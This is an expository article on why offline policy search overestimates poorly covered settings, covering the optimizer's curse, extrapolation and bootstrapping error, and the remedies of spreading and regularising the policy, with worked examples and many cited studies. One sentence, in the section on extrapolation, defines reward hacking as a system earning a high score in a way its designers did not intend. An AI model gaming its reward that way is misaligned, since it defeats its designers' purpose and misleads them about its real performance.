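# Why offline policy search overestimates poorly covered parameter settings, and how regularisation limits the error

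## What offline policy search does with a log of past trials

Offline policy search methods use a fixed log of past trials to choose how to set something, such as the dose of a drug, the weights in a ranking formula or the gains of an industrial controller. A computer fits a function to the log that predicts how well any policy, or way of choosing, would do, then searches for the policy with the highest prediction. The search finishes before anyone runs a new trial. These methods are part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning to act from rewards. Statisticians and operations researchers study much the same problem as offline or off-policy learning. A well-known weakness is that the predictions can be far too high where the log holds few trials, and an unrestricted search tends to end up there. The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a term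 or constraint that restricts the search.

Most reinforcement learning works by trial and error, with new trials after every change to the system. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) gives expense and danger as the reasons to avoid new trials in fields such as robotics, education, healthcare and driving. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the offline setting as one where the dataset stays fixed throughout training and the result is used only once training ends. An online learner that wrongly rates a choice as excellent will soon try it, get a poor reward and lower the rating. Offline training removes this safeguard, and Prudencio and colleagues point out that many standard algorithms depend on it.

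### The log and the settings

A complete line in the log records the context (the facts available before the choice, such as a patient's age and test results), the setting tried, the probability with which the system chose that setting, and the reward that followed. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) describes logs of this form from search engines, recommender systems and ad placement. It calls such data biased, because the settings the old system chose most often take up most of the log, and incomplete, because each line lacks the rewards that other settings would have earned in the same context.

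Real logs often have further gaps. Doctors do not write down the probability with which they prescribed a dose, so Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Off-Policy Learning for Dosage Combinations*, estimate it from the patient records themselves. Sometimes even the setting is absent. Guerrero, González and Rojas (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Counterfactual Tuning for Compressor Pressure Control*, retune a simulated compressor's pressure controller from historical data. Plant archives often omit the controller's gains, the numbers that fix how strongly it reacts to an error, and so the first job is to reconstruct them from the recorded signals. (Their method also allows a few short new tests, which puts it just outside strictly offline search.)

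"Parameter space" here means the set of available settings, which can be large. *Offline Contextual Bandits for Wireless Network Optimization* (Suau, Agapitos and colleagues, 2021) chooses 14 configuration parameters for each of 2,945 cells in a 4G mobile network, using nine days of logs containing about 295,000 parameter changes. Any combination within the allowed ranges was a candidate. In *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024), a setting is a list of weights that determines how much clicks, shares, viewing time and other signals count in a recommender system's decisions, and the reward is a broader business goal such as long-term user retention.

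A rule for choosing settings has its own parameters, usually written as θ, such as the weights of a neural network. Searching over θ raises the same problem as searching over settings directly, because the only evidence about a value of θ is the logged trials of the settings the rule would choose with that value. In the compressor case, the gains are both settings for an engineer to pick and parameters of a rule that turns a pressure error into a new position for the inlet vanes.

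### Policies, coverage and support

A policy, π, is a rule for choosing a setting, usually a probability distribution π(a | x) over settings a given a context x. A rule that always makes the same choice in the same context is the special case with probability 1 on one setting. The logging policy, β, is the policy that made the choices in the log; many authors call it the behaviour policy. It may be an algorithm, a ward full of doctors or a deliberate randomised experiment. The value of a policy is the average reward it would earn in use,

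$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,a)\big],$$

where r(x, a) is the true mean reward of setting a in context x. Nobody knows r, so a search has to work with an estimate of V.

In this invented example, a log holds 1,000 trials of five settings, A to E. Each trial succeeds (reward 1) or fails (reward 0). There is no context, so a policy is five probabilities that add up to 1. The trial counts happen to match the logging policy's probabilities exactly. The last column shows the true success rates, which someone running the search would not know.

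| Setting | Logged trials | Logging probability | Success rate in the log | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.600 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 300 | 0.300 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| C | 80 | 0.080 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| D | 16 | 0.016 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| E | 4 | 0.004 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

The logging policy's true value is the average of the last column, weighted by the logging probabilities: 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.08 × 0.52 + 0.016 × 0.40 + 0.004 × 0.30 ≈ 0.514.

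Coverage is the amount of logged data on the settings a policy would choose. For example, the log has 600 trials relevant to a policy that always picks A, but only four for one that always picks E.

The support of a policy is the set of settings to which it gives non-zero probability. Many results assume common support, which means that the logging policy gives some probability to every setting that the new policy might choose. Full support is a stronger condition, which requires the logging policy to give every setting some probability in every context. Statisticians call such conditions overlap or positivity. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) states its condition with a floor η > 0 that no logging probability may go below. A setting either has support or doesn't, but coverage is a matter of degree, and the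 floor can be so low that a supported setting is still poorly covered. In the table, η = 0.004 is low enough for setting E to meet all of these conditions with only four trials.

If the logging policy never tries some options, more logging under the same policy does not help. Swaminathan and Joachims note that it is then easy to construct cases in which learning stays suboptimal however long the log grows. In *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions*, Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues (2026) study a common version of this problem, in which an article or video joins a catalogue after the logging has ended. They describe each option by features (for a thumbnail, the characters shown and the position and size of the title) and learn about new combinations from features already in the log. This requires assumptions about how the features interact.

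The importance weight of a logged choice compares the two policies:

$$w(x,a) = \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\beta(a \mid x)}.$$

For a policy that splits its choices evenly between A and B, each logged trial of A gets a weight of 0.5/0.6, about 0.83, and each trial of B gets 0.5/0.3, about 1.67. The other trials get zero. For a policy that always picks E, each of the four trials of E gets a weight of 1/0.004, or 250.

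### Three kinds of learned objective

A learned objective is a function fitted to the log that predicts how good a setting or a policy is. The simplest is a reward model, r̂(x, a), which predicts the reward of one setting in one context. Fitting it is ordinary regression on the logged rewards. To predict the value of a policy, one averages the model's predictions over the logged contexts and over the settings the policy would choose:

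$$\hat V_{\text{model}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{a}\pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a).$$

*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) calls this the direct method. For the five settings, the obvious reward model is the fourth column of the table. When there are too many settings for each to have its own average, a single function has to cover them all, and it will also return predictions for settings that no trial tested. Suau and colleagues trained a neural network of this sort to predict the data rate per user from the state of the mobile network and the 14 parameters.

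Many problems involve a sequence of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Here the usual objective is a value function. Write s for the current situation, or state, which plays the part of the context. The function Q^π(s, a) is the total reward to expect from choosing a in state s and following policy π from then on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. It satisfies

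$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\big],$$

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the choice π makes there. Fitting uses this equation directly. For each logged step, the algorithm adjusts its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the observed reward plus γ times its own current estimate of Q(s′, a′). The log contains s′, but it need not contain a trial of a′ in that state, so part of the target may itself be a prediction about an untested choice.

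*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used value functions to learn insulin doses for the first day after heart surgery, training on the records of 5,228 patients. On held-out patients from the same database, the learned policy's return was 0.0 according to a fitted value function, against −1.29 for the clinicians. The clinicians' return comes from doses that patients received, while the policy's is a prediction.

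An importance-weighted estimate needs no model of the reward. It multiplies each logged reward by its importance weight and takes the average:

$$\hat V_{\text{IW}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\beta(a_i \mid x_i)}\,r_i.$$

Setting a appears in the log with probability β(a | x), and the weight divides by that probability, so on average the estimate counts each setting as often as the new policy would choose it. Under common support, the estimate is therefore unbiased for any one policy fixed in advance, so its errors would average out to zero over many repetitions of the logging. For the even split between A and B, with 300 successes on A and 162 on B, the estimate is (0.83 × 300 + 1.67 × 162)/1,000, which equals 0.52 with unrounded weights. The true value is 0.525.

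When settings are on a continuous scale, a policy that picks a single exact point will almost never match a logged trial. Jeunen and colleagues therefore spread the policy into a bell curve around its chosen weights. They compute the estimate as if they would deploy the whole curve, then deploy only its centre. The doubly robust estimator, which Kishimoto and colleagues build on, is a hybrid that starts from a reward model and adds an importance-weighted correction for the model's errors on the logged trials.

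### Fitting, then maximising

Whichever objective a practitioner picks, the rest of the procedure is the same. Liu and colleagues divide it into policy evaluation, which builds a value estimate for every admissible policy, and policy optimisation, which finds the policy with the highest estimate. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Magical Policy Search*, named the recipe surrogate objective policy search, since the search climbs a stand-in for the true objective. They write it as

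$$\hat\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\;\hat v(\pi \mid D) - \lambda\,c(\pi).$$

Π is the set of policies under consideration, D is the log and v̂ is the learned objective. The function c measures a policy's complexity, which the user can define, and λ ≥ 0 sets how heavily complexity is weighted. With λ = 0, the search simply maximises v̂. Levine and Koltun's 2013 paper on guided policy search is credited with an earlier version that used importance weights. Some value-function methods, including Q-learning, combine learning and maximisation, because the target for each logged step is computed using the highest-scoring action in the next state.

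The method of maximising v̂ depends on the size of the space. With only a few settings, one can compare all the predictions and choose the setting with the largest. Suau and colleagues had too many combinations of 14 parameters to enumerate, so they started from a random combination, repeatedly adjusted it in the direction in which the predicted data rate rose fastest, and restarted several times to avoid getting stuck on a minor peak. Thomas and Brunskill used CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimiser that scores batches of candidates and moves towards the better ones. All these procedures use only v̂, without any measurement of the true value during the search.

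Thomas and Brunskill proved that, under mild conditions on the policies and the objective, the value of the policy this recipe returns converges to that of the best policy in Π as the log grows without limit. The proof assumes plain maximisation, an estimate that converges to the true value for every policy, and a search that finds the maximum. Because the result applies only in the limit of unlimited data, it does not bound the error for setting E, which has four trials in the table.

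On that table, the plain search puts all the probability on E, with a predicted value of 0.75. The predicted value of any policy is a weighted average of the five logged success rates, so no mixture can score above the best single setting. Importance weighting gives the same prediction, because E succeeded three times, each success has a weight of 250, and 750/1,000 is 0.75. The policy's true value is 0.30. Overestimation, the amount by which the predicted value of the chosen policy exceeds its true value, is therefore 0.45.

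The old logging policy would have kept a success rate of 0.514, so the new policy produces about 214 fewer successes over the next 1,000 trials. The best setting is B, with a true rate of 0.55. Its logged rate was only 0.01 lower, at 0.54, but B ranked third in the log, behind E and C. The same error can occur in medical dosing. According to *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), value-based learning from a fixed dataset may assign erroneously high values to treatments with too little support in the data.

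## Why predicted values come out too high where data are thin

Setting E won the search with a logged success rate of 0.75 over four trials, although its true rate was 0.30. Luck explains that error, but other offline searches go wrong without it. Maximising selects estimates that happen to be too high. A fitted function extends trends into regions where nobody ran a trial. In problems with a sequence of decisions, a value function is also trained on its own mistaken predictions. These causes often occur together, but more data of the same kind fixes only some of them.

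### Selection among noisy estimates

A success rate measured over a few trials is a noisy estimate. Its standard error, the typical distance between the logged rate and the true one, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a setting with true rate p and n trials. This is 0.02 for A, with 600 trials, and 0.23 for E, with four. E's logged rate can be too high or too low, but over many logs of the same size it would average 0.30, its true rate.

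To have much chance of winning, E needs at least three successes in four trials. The probability of that is

$$4 \times 0.3^3 \times 0.7 + 0.3^4 = 0.0756 + 0.0081 \approx 0.084.$$

E's estimated rate averages 0.77 in this 8.4% of logs and 0.26 in the rest. The average over all logs is the correct 0.30, but the search returns E almost only in the first group, where the estimate is on average 0.47 too high.

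The 8.4% risk applies to each poorly covered setting, and large parameter spaces contain many of them. With 20 settings like E, each with four trials and a true rate of 0.30, the chance that at least one scores three or more is 1 − 0.916²⁰, or about 83%. If each had 300 trials instead, a logged rate of 0.55 would be more than nine standard errors above the true rate, so none would realistically beat B. Thin data make errors larger in both directions, and the search favours settings with upward errors because it picks the highest logged rate.

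Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They considered a decision maker who estimates the value of several alternatives and always takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased given the true values, the chosen alternative is worth less than its estimate on average. Many authors use the older term "winner's curse", which comes from auctions in which the winning bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value.

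The proof is short. Let vᵢ be the true value of setting i and v̂ᵢ an unbiased estimate of it, so that E[v̂ᵢ] = vᵢ. Pick any setting j before seeing the data. The largest estimate is at least as large as v̂ⱼ in every possible log, because j is one of the candidates. Taking averages over logs gives E[maxᵢ v̂ᵢ] ≥ vⱼ. This holds for every j, including the setting that is truly best. Writing i* for the setting the search selects,

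$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i \hat v_i\Big] \;\ge\; \max_i v_i \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[v_{i^*}\big].$$

The first inequality is strict whenever another setting has some chance of scoring above the truly best one. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) derives the same result from Jensen's inequality for several treatments tested on a common sequence of patients. If none of the treatments has any effect, the winner's apparent effect is entirely selection bias.

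The chain of inequalities also splits the disappointment into the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the best available value and the value lost by picking the wrong setting. In the five-setting log, the first part is 0.75 − 0.55 = 0.20 and the second is 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25.

Smith and Winkler measured the optimizer's curse for alternatives with equal true values and independent, normally distributed errors. Ben-Haim (2019) reprints their figures in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations with three alternatives, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten, so each extra alternative increases it, but by less each time. Smith and Winkler then spaced three true values a fixed distance apart. The original paper understated the disappointment in this case because of a simulation error, which they corrected in *Correction to "The Optimizer's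 Curse"* (2007). Distances and disappointments below are in standard deviations of the estimates.

| Distance between true values | Chance of picking the best | Disappointment, 2006 | Disappointment, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The old figures appear to leave out the second part of the disappointment. At a distance of 2, for example, the decision maker picks a worse alternative 8% of the time and usually loses 2 by doing so, which accounts for the missing 0.16. The uncorrected figures still appear in Ben-Haim's notes and elsewhere, and they make the curse seem to fade much faster than it does.

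Errors cause less overestimation when all the alternatives share them. In another of Smith and Winkler's examples, two alternatives have equal true values, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the search picks it. If the two errors are always the same, the winner's estimate is too high only half the time, and its error averages zero. Errors are independent when each setting is tried separately, as in the five-setting log.

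When a policy depends on context, the search takes a separate maximum in each context, so modest errors in each can add up to a large overall error. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, tested this in a simulation of refugee resettlement across 43 locations in the United States. They made each person's chance of a job depend on the person and the location, but not on the match between the two. Because every location was also full, no reassignment could raise the employment rate. They fitted models to 33,000 simulated placements, used them to assign 1,000 new arrivals, and then used the same models to predict the outcome. With boosted decision trees, the kind of model used in one influential study of the problem, the predicted gain in employment was around 60%. Two other kinds of model predicted smaller gains, which were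 also spurious.

Published studies of refugee matching report gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that the method of evaluation can produce such figures when there is nothing to gain, but it does not show that those policies fail. The method is common. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers from 2015 to 2024 in the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model, optimised a decision with it and reported the improvement. Of these, 53 measured the improvement with a fitted model, and 35 used the same model they had optimised the decision with.

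If noise were the only problem, a second log would be enough to detect it, because E's rate in new trials would average 0.30 regardless of its score in the first log. But errors that come from the form of the model can remain no matter how much new data is collected.

### Extrapolation beyond the log

Suppose a setting is a number x between 0 and 1, with true value

$$f(x) = 1 - 4(x - 0.5)^2.$$

The value peaks at 1 when x = 0.5 and falls to 0 at both ends. The old system only chose settings between 0.2 and 0.4, but often enough for noise to be negligible. The logged values are 0.64 at x = 0.2 and 0.96 at x = 0.4. A straight line through these points has a slope of 0.32/0.2 = 1.6, so the reward model is r̂(x) = 0.64 + 1.6(x − 0.2).

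| x | Predicted value | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.84 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 1.44 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 1.92 | 0.00 | 1.92 |

The error at any x is 4(x − 0.2)(x − 0.4). Inside the logged range the two brackets have opposite signs, so the line is too low, but never by more than 0.04. To the right of the range both brackets are positive and growing, so the line is increasingly too high. By x = 1 the error is 48 times the largest error inside the range. A practitioner who tested the model on held-out logged trials would see only the small errors, because those trials come from the same range.

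The search makes full use of the false trend. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review of methods for designing things such as proteins and materials from fixed datasets, describe the same kind of climb that Suau and colleagues used to tune a mobile network. Each step follows the slope of the fitted function:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla \hat r(x_t),$$

where η is the step size. In the example, the slope is 1.6 everywhere, so a step size of 0.1 moves x by 0.16 each time. Starting from 0.4, the search passes the true peak on its first step and hits the limit of 1 on its fourth. Kim and colleagues call this "objective hacking", by analogy with reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

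The trend pointed in the right direction at first. A short move to x = 0.5 would have reached a true value of 1.00, higher than anything in the log. The search did badly because it followed the trend too far.

Whether a straight line overestimates or underestimates values beyond the data depends on how the true curve bends. If the curve bends upwards there, the line underestimates. Searching over many settings still tends to produce overestimates, because some trends run too high and others too low, and the highest prediction lies along one that runs too high. A system with 14 parameters, such as the mobile network, has many more directions in which a trend can be wrong than a system with one.

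This kind of error can occur even when the log covers the whole range. In another example from Bastani and colleagues, the reward climbs steadily to a maximum at some setting t₀ and then drops to 0 at t = 1. The log contains unlimited noise-free data spread evenly between 0 and 1. A least-squares line through the origin has a slope of (1 + t₀)/2 times the maximum reward. With t₀ = 0.99, the line predicts 99.5% of the maximum at t = 1, where the true reward is 0. Only 1% of the data falls where the line fails badly, so the average squared error is at most about 2% of the squared maximum. Two analysts working from separate halves of the data would fit the same line and confirm each other's answer.

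The example works because ordinary fitting minimises the average error over the log, so each region counts in proportion to its share of the trials. In the five-setting log, E's four trials make up 0.4% of the total. A model with one average per setting can still match them exactly, but fitting a smoother model with few parameters will reduce accuracy at E to improve the fit slightly at A. More flexible models are not limited to a straight line, but the log does not determine their predictions where there are no trials. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, point out that a neural network's predictions for unlogged choices are sometimes arbitrarily high.

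### Error growth in sequential problems

Learning a value function spreads these errors. The target for Q̂(s, a) includes the algorithm's own estimate Q̂(s′, a′), a practice called bootstrapping. The data may contain no trial of a′ in s′, and any error in Q̂(s′, a′) passes back to Q̂(s, a), even though the data do contain a trial of a in s.

The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Let εₜ be the error in the estimated value at step t, and suppose each round of fitting adds a new error e of its own. Then

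$$\varepsilon_t = e + \gamma\,\varepsilon_{t+1} = e\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{e}{1-\gamma}.$$

At γ = 0.99, the total error is 100e. Shorter problems accumulate less error, about 9.6e over ten steps and 63e over a hundred. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) shows that the error at the start is exactly the sum of the later fitting errors along the chain, for any value function at any point in training.

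The factor of 100 applies only if the errors have the same sign. If they are independent and as often negative as positive, they partly cancel, and errors of typical size e typically add up to about 7e at γ = 0.99. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* gives the corresponding rule without discounting, in which the squared error grows in proportion to the number of steps. Discounting stops this growth after around 1/(1 − γ) steps.

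Maximisation removes much of the cancelling. The Q-learning target contains a maximum:

$$y = r + \gamma\,\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a').$$

With ten actions of equal true value and independent estimation errors of standard deviation σ, the largest estimate is on average 1.54σ too high. If this recurs at every step, with a discount factor of 0.99, the excess builds up to 0.99 × 1.54σ/0.01, or about 152σ. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximising selects the optimistic error and bootstrapping then spreads it to other estimates. Offline, the log may also contain no example of the selected action in that state, in which case no later data will correct the error.

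With neural networks, the overestimate can be larger than this sum suggests, because changing one estimate also changes its neighbours. Suppose an update that raises Q̂(s, a) by one unit also raises the untested Q̂(s′, a′) by κ units. The target then rises by γκ. If γκ is greater than 1, each update raises the target more than the estimate, so the gap widens and both grow without limit. This happens, for example, when γ = 0.99 and κ = 1.1. Gulcehre and colleagues describe this loop and prove that ordinary gradient descent can diverge in this way.

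A partial remedy is to bootstrap less often by adding up several logged rewards before using an estimate. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) gives the error factor for updates that span h steps as 1/(1 − γ^h) instead of 1/(1 − γ). For h = 5 and γ = 0.99, this is about 20 instead of 100. However, a longer stretch of logged rewards reflects the logged choices. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* shows that if those choices were poor, the longer update pulls the estimate systematically away from the value of a better policy, and that no single length suits every logged action.

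### Experiments on simulated robots and games

The best-known demonstration comes from Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They used "extrapolation error" for the unrealistic values a learner assigns to combinations of state and action that are missing from the log, and traced it to a mismatch between the policy's choices and the logged ones. Their test task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward. The learner was DDPG, a standard algorithm of the time that trains one neural network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. Without any contact with the simulator, it learned from each of three logs:

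- **Final buffer.** Another DDPG learner trained for a million steps with heavy random noise added to its actions (a Gaussian noise setting of 0.5). The log held everything it did, good and bad.
- **Concurrent.** Two DDPG learners trained side by side for a million steps on identical data. One of them controlled the robot, with a noise setting of 0.1. The other only learned from the recordings.
- **Imitation.** A fully trained DDPG policy supplied a million steps of expert behaviour.

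In all three cases the offline learner did much worse than the policy that had collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The concurrent test is the most informative because the two learners shared an algorithm and a dataset, differing in their starting networks and in whether their own choices shaped the data. The learner that controlled the robot kept stable value estimates, while the passive one fell well behind in every trial. When the active learner overrated an action, it tried the action and recorded the result, but the passive learner could overrate an action that its partner never took, so the data held no result to correct the error.

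The large, varied log did not solve the problem either, and with expert data the estimates diverged rapidly. The offline learner soon gave higher values to actions the expert had not taken, because the log contained no examples of those actions failing. Fujimoto and colleagues note that extrapolation error is not necessarily positive, but it becomes a persistent overestimate once the algorithm maximises over the estimated values.

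These experiments are old, and the algorithm that failed in them had no protection against thin data. Early methods with such protection also had limits. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when the logged data came from a single policy, both standard algorithms and existing offline ones failed to outperform that policy.

Gulcehre and colleagues tried to separate the effect of selection from that of extrapolation, using logs of nine Atari video games cut down to various sizes. They trained Double DQN, a version of Q-learning that chooses the next action with one network and scores it with another, so that the second network does not automatically repeat the error that led the first to choose the action. Double DQN still overestimated values severely, and more so with smaller logs. A second method, which learned only the value of the logged behaviour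 and did not maximise until after training, drastically reduced the overestimation at every log size. Gulcehre and colleagues conclude that extrapolation contributes more than selection here. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Double DQN's two networks are newer and older copies of the same network and share many of their errors.

Artificial tasks make it easier to see how value errors grow with the horizon. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) explains that standard benchmarks lack an exact optimal value for comparison. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) used a "combination lock" task with 256 to 4,096 steps, where the true value of every action is known, to compare 1-step and 64-step Q-learning updates. The 1-step updates accumulated large value errors.

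Recent methods that include regularisation still overestimate. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran trained policies from 1,000 randomly selected states and compared the predicted discounted return with the actual one. On a log from a moderately good policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the gap was 132.85 for TD3BC, which keeps the policy near the logged actions. It was 36.24 for CQL, which lowers the estimates for unlogged actions, and 17.45 for their method, which computes its targets at actions with less uncertain values. When half the log came from an expert, the gaps were 341.42, 32.76 and 16.43 respectively.

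A larger gap did not always mean a worse policy. On the first of these logs, TD3BC had the largest gap of the three, yet it scored 48.3 on the benchmark's performance scale, slightly above the 46.4 of Zhang and colleagues' method. On a maze task, however, TD3BC had a gap of 110.08 and scored 10.6, while the method with the smaller gap, 79.42, scored 87.4. Overestimation does most harm when it differs between actions, because a similar excess in all the estimates for a state leaves their ranking unchanged, as with the shared errors in Smith and Winkler's example.

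### When thin data do not inflate values

Scarce data do not always make predictions too high. If a policy is fixed in advance, an unbiased estimate of its value stays unbiased however few trials there are, because no search has picked the policy for its lucky results. Selection also matters little when a well-covered setting is far better than the rest. If B's true rate were 0.95, E would have to succeed in all four of its trials to beat it, which happens in 0.8% of logs.

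The error also depends on how the model fills gaps in the data. Gulcehre and colleagues note that a value table usually leaves untried actions at a default of 0, whereas a neural network extrapolates. If all rewards are positive, 0 is an underestimate and the search avoids untried actions. If rewards are penalties, and therefore negative, the same default makes every untried action look better than any action in the log.

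Some models shrink their predictions towards an average when there is little evidence. For example, one could add 100 imaginary trials to each of the five settings, at the log's overall success rate of 0.517. E's estimate then drops from 0.75 to 0.526, which is still well above its true rate of 0.30 but below B's estimate of 0.534, now the highest. Smith and Winkler recommended a Bayesian form of this adjustment and showed that it removes the curse if the assumed spread of true values is right. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, reports that its author proposed a similar analysis in a paper published a year after Smith and Winkler's.

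Shrinkage can also create overestimates. Bastani and colleagues give an example with two locations and people who differ in a score x, which averages zero. A person's outcome is bx in either location, with b positive. The model has one coefficient for x that applies in both locations and another that is added in the second. Almost everyone in the log went to the second location, so the two coefficients are hard to estimate separately. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, splits the effect equally between them. The model correctly predicts bx for the second location but predicts only bx/2 for the first, which is too high for people with a negative x.

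For someone with x = −1, the prediction is −b in the familiar location and −b/2 in the rare one, so the policy sends everyone with a negative score to the rare location. The predicted gain, averaged over the whole population, approaches b/(2√(2π)), about 0.2b, but the true gain is zero. A second model trained on a separate sample has the same error. In the five-setting log, pulling a poorly covered setting towards the average was safe because the average could not beat the best setting. For a person with poor prospects, an average outcome is better than any location can provide, so a prediction pulled towards the average is too high.

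## Why a peaked policy exploits these errors, and how to detect it

How much the errors in individual settings affect a policy's predicted value depends on how the policy spreads its probability. A peaked policy puts nearly all its probability on one setting or a narrow range of settings, so its predicted value includes almost all of the error there. Plain maximisation produces peaked policies by default. Practitioners can check the log for this problem before trusting a result. The checks take little computing, but an estimate can pass any one of them and still be badly wrong.

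### How spreading changes the error

Let εₐ = r̂(a) − r(a) be the error in the predicted reward of setting a. The predicted and true values of a policy are both averages weighted by its probabilities, so the difference between them is

$$\hat V(\pi) - V(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\varepsilon_a.$$

In the five-setting log, a policy that always picks E has E's error of 0.45. A policy that picks each setting with probability 0.2 has an error of (0 − 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.10 + 0.45)/5, or 0.114.

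If the errors are independent, with standard deviations σₐ, the variance of the predicted value of a policy fixed in advance is

$$\operatorname{Var}\big[\hat V(\pi)\big] = \sum_a \pi(a)^2\,\sigma_a^2.$$

Squaring shrinks small probabilities much more than large ones, so 0.2 becomes 0.04 while 1 stays at 1. If a single reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest possible when rewards are 0 or 1, the logged rate of a setting with n trials has a standard error of 0.5/√n. The standard error of the policy's estimated value is 0.25 with all the weight on E and 0.057 with the weight spread evenly over the five settings. E still accounts for 76% of the variance under the even spread.

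A peaked policy is safe if the peak is well covered. Always picking A, for example, gives a standard error of only 0.020. An even spread uses poor settings as often as good ones, so its true value is 0.454, below the logging policy's 0.514.

The variance formula applies to a policy chosen before seeing the data, but a search chooses afterwards, which makes peaked policies even riskier. In the earlier example of ten equally good actions, the highest estimate was on average 1.54σ too high. Requiring the policy to split its choices equally between the two actions with the highest estimates would reduce the average overestimate to 1.27σ, and requiring it to use all ten equally would reduce it to zero.

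Spreading helps less when errors are correlated. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ and all have the same σ, the variance is

$$\sigma^2\Big[\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_a \pi(a)^2\Big].$$

With five settings and ρ = 0.5, spreading the policy evenly reduces the standard error only to 0.77σ, compared with 0.45σ for independent errors, because spreading cannot remove the error the settings share.

### Why the search ends at a single setting

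The earlier search put all its probability on E because the predicted value is linear in the policy's probabilities. Each 0.1 of probability moved from C to E raises the predicted value by 0.02, so it keeps rising until C has none left. Unless two settings tie for the highest prediction, the policy with the highest predicted value therefore always puts all its probability on one setting. The same holds for importance-weighted estimates. When there are contexts, a sufficiently flexible policy puts all its probability on one setting in each context.

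Gradient search on a neural network narrows in the same way. Such a network usually outputs a score θₐ for each setting and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, π(a) = exp(θₐ)/Σ_b exp(θ_b). The slope of the predicted value with respect to one score is

$$\frac{\partial \hat V}{\partial \theta_a} = \pi(a)\,\big[\hat r(a) - \hat V(\pi)\big].$$

A score therefore rises if its setting has an above-average prediction and falls if the prediction is below average. When all five settings start with equal probability, the average is 0.568. Only E's prediction is higher, so E's score rises and the other four fall from the first step. As E gains probability, the average climbs towards 0.75, so the other four scores keep falling.

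If the search starts from the logging policy, the average starts at 0.517, and B's score at first rises about seven times as fast as E's because B already has 75 times E's probability. B's score stops rising once the average passes 0.54, and the search still ends at E if it runs for enough steps. Stopping early would give a better policy here, but only because the logging policy happened to favour a good setting.

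On a continuous scale, centring a bell-shaped policy on the highest point of the learned objective and then narrowing it can raise its predicted value. Thomas and Brunskill report that searches on importance-weighted estimates tend to find policies that look near optimal but are quite bad. They mention earlier work that penalised nearly deterministic policies, an idea related to the entropy penalty.

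### Flexible policies that copy the log

A very flexible policy can overfit even when rewards have no noise and the logging policy tried every setting equally often. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models*, traced this to a property of the objective. In a contextual bandit, one choice is made per context, and the log records only the reward of that choice. An overparameterised model has enough parameters to optimise its objective exactly at every logged context.

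They call an objective "action-stable" if the same prediction is the best fit at a given context whichever action the logging policy drew there. Fitting a reward model by squared error is action-stable, because predicting the true reward of every action gives zero error whichever action was logged. Policy-based objectives multiply the policy's probability of the logged action by some number, which for importance weighting is the reward divided by the logging probability. The best fit gives the logged action a probability of 1 if that number is positive and 0 if it is negative. The best fit therefore depends on which action was drawn, unless the number is positive for exactly one action.

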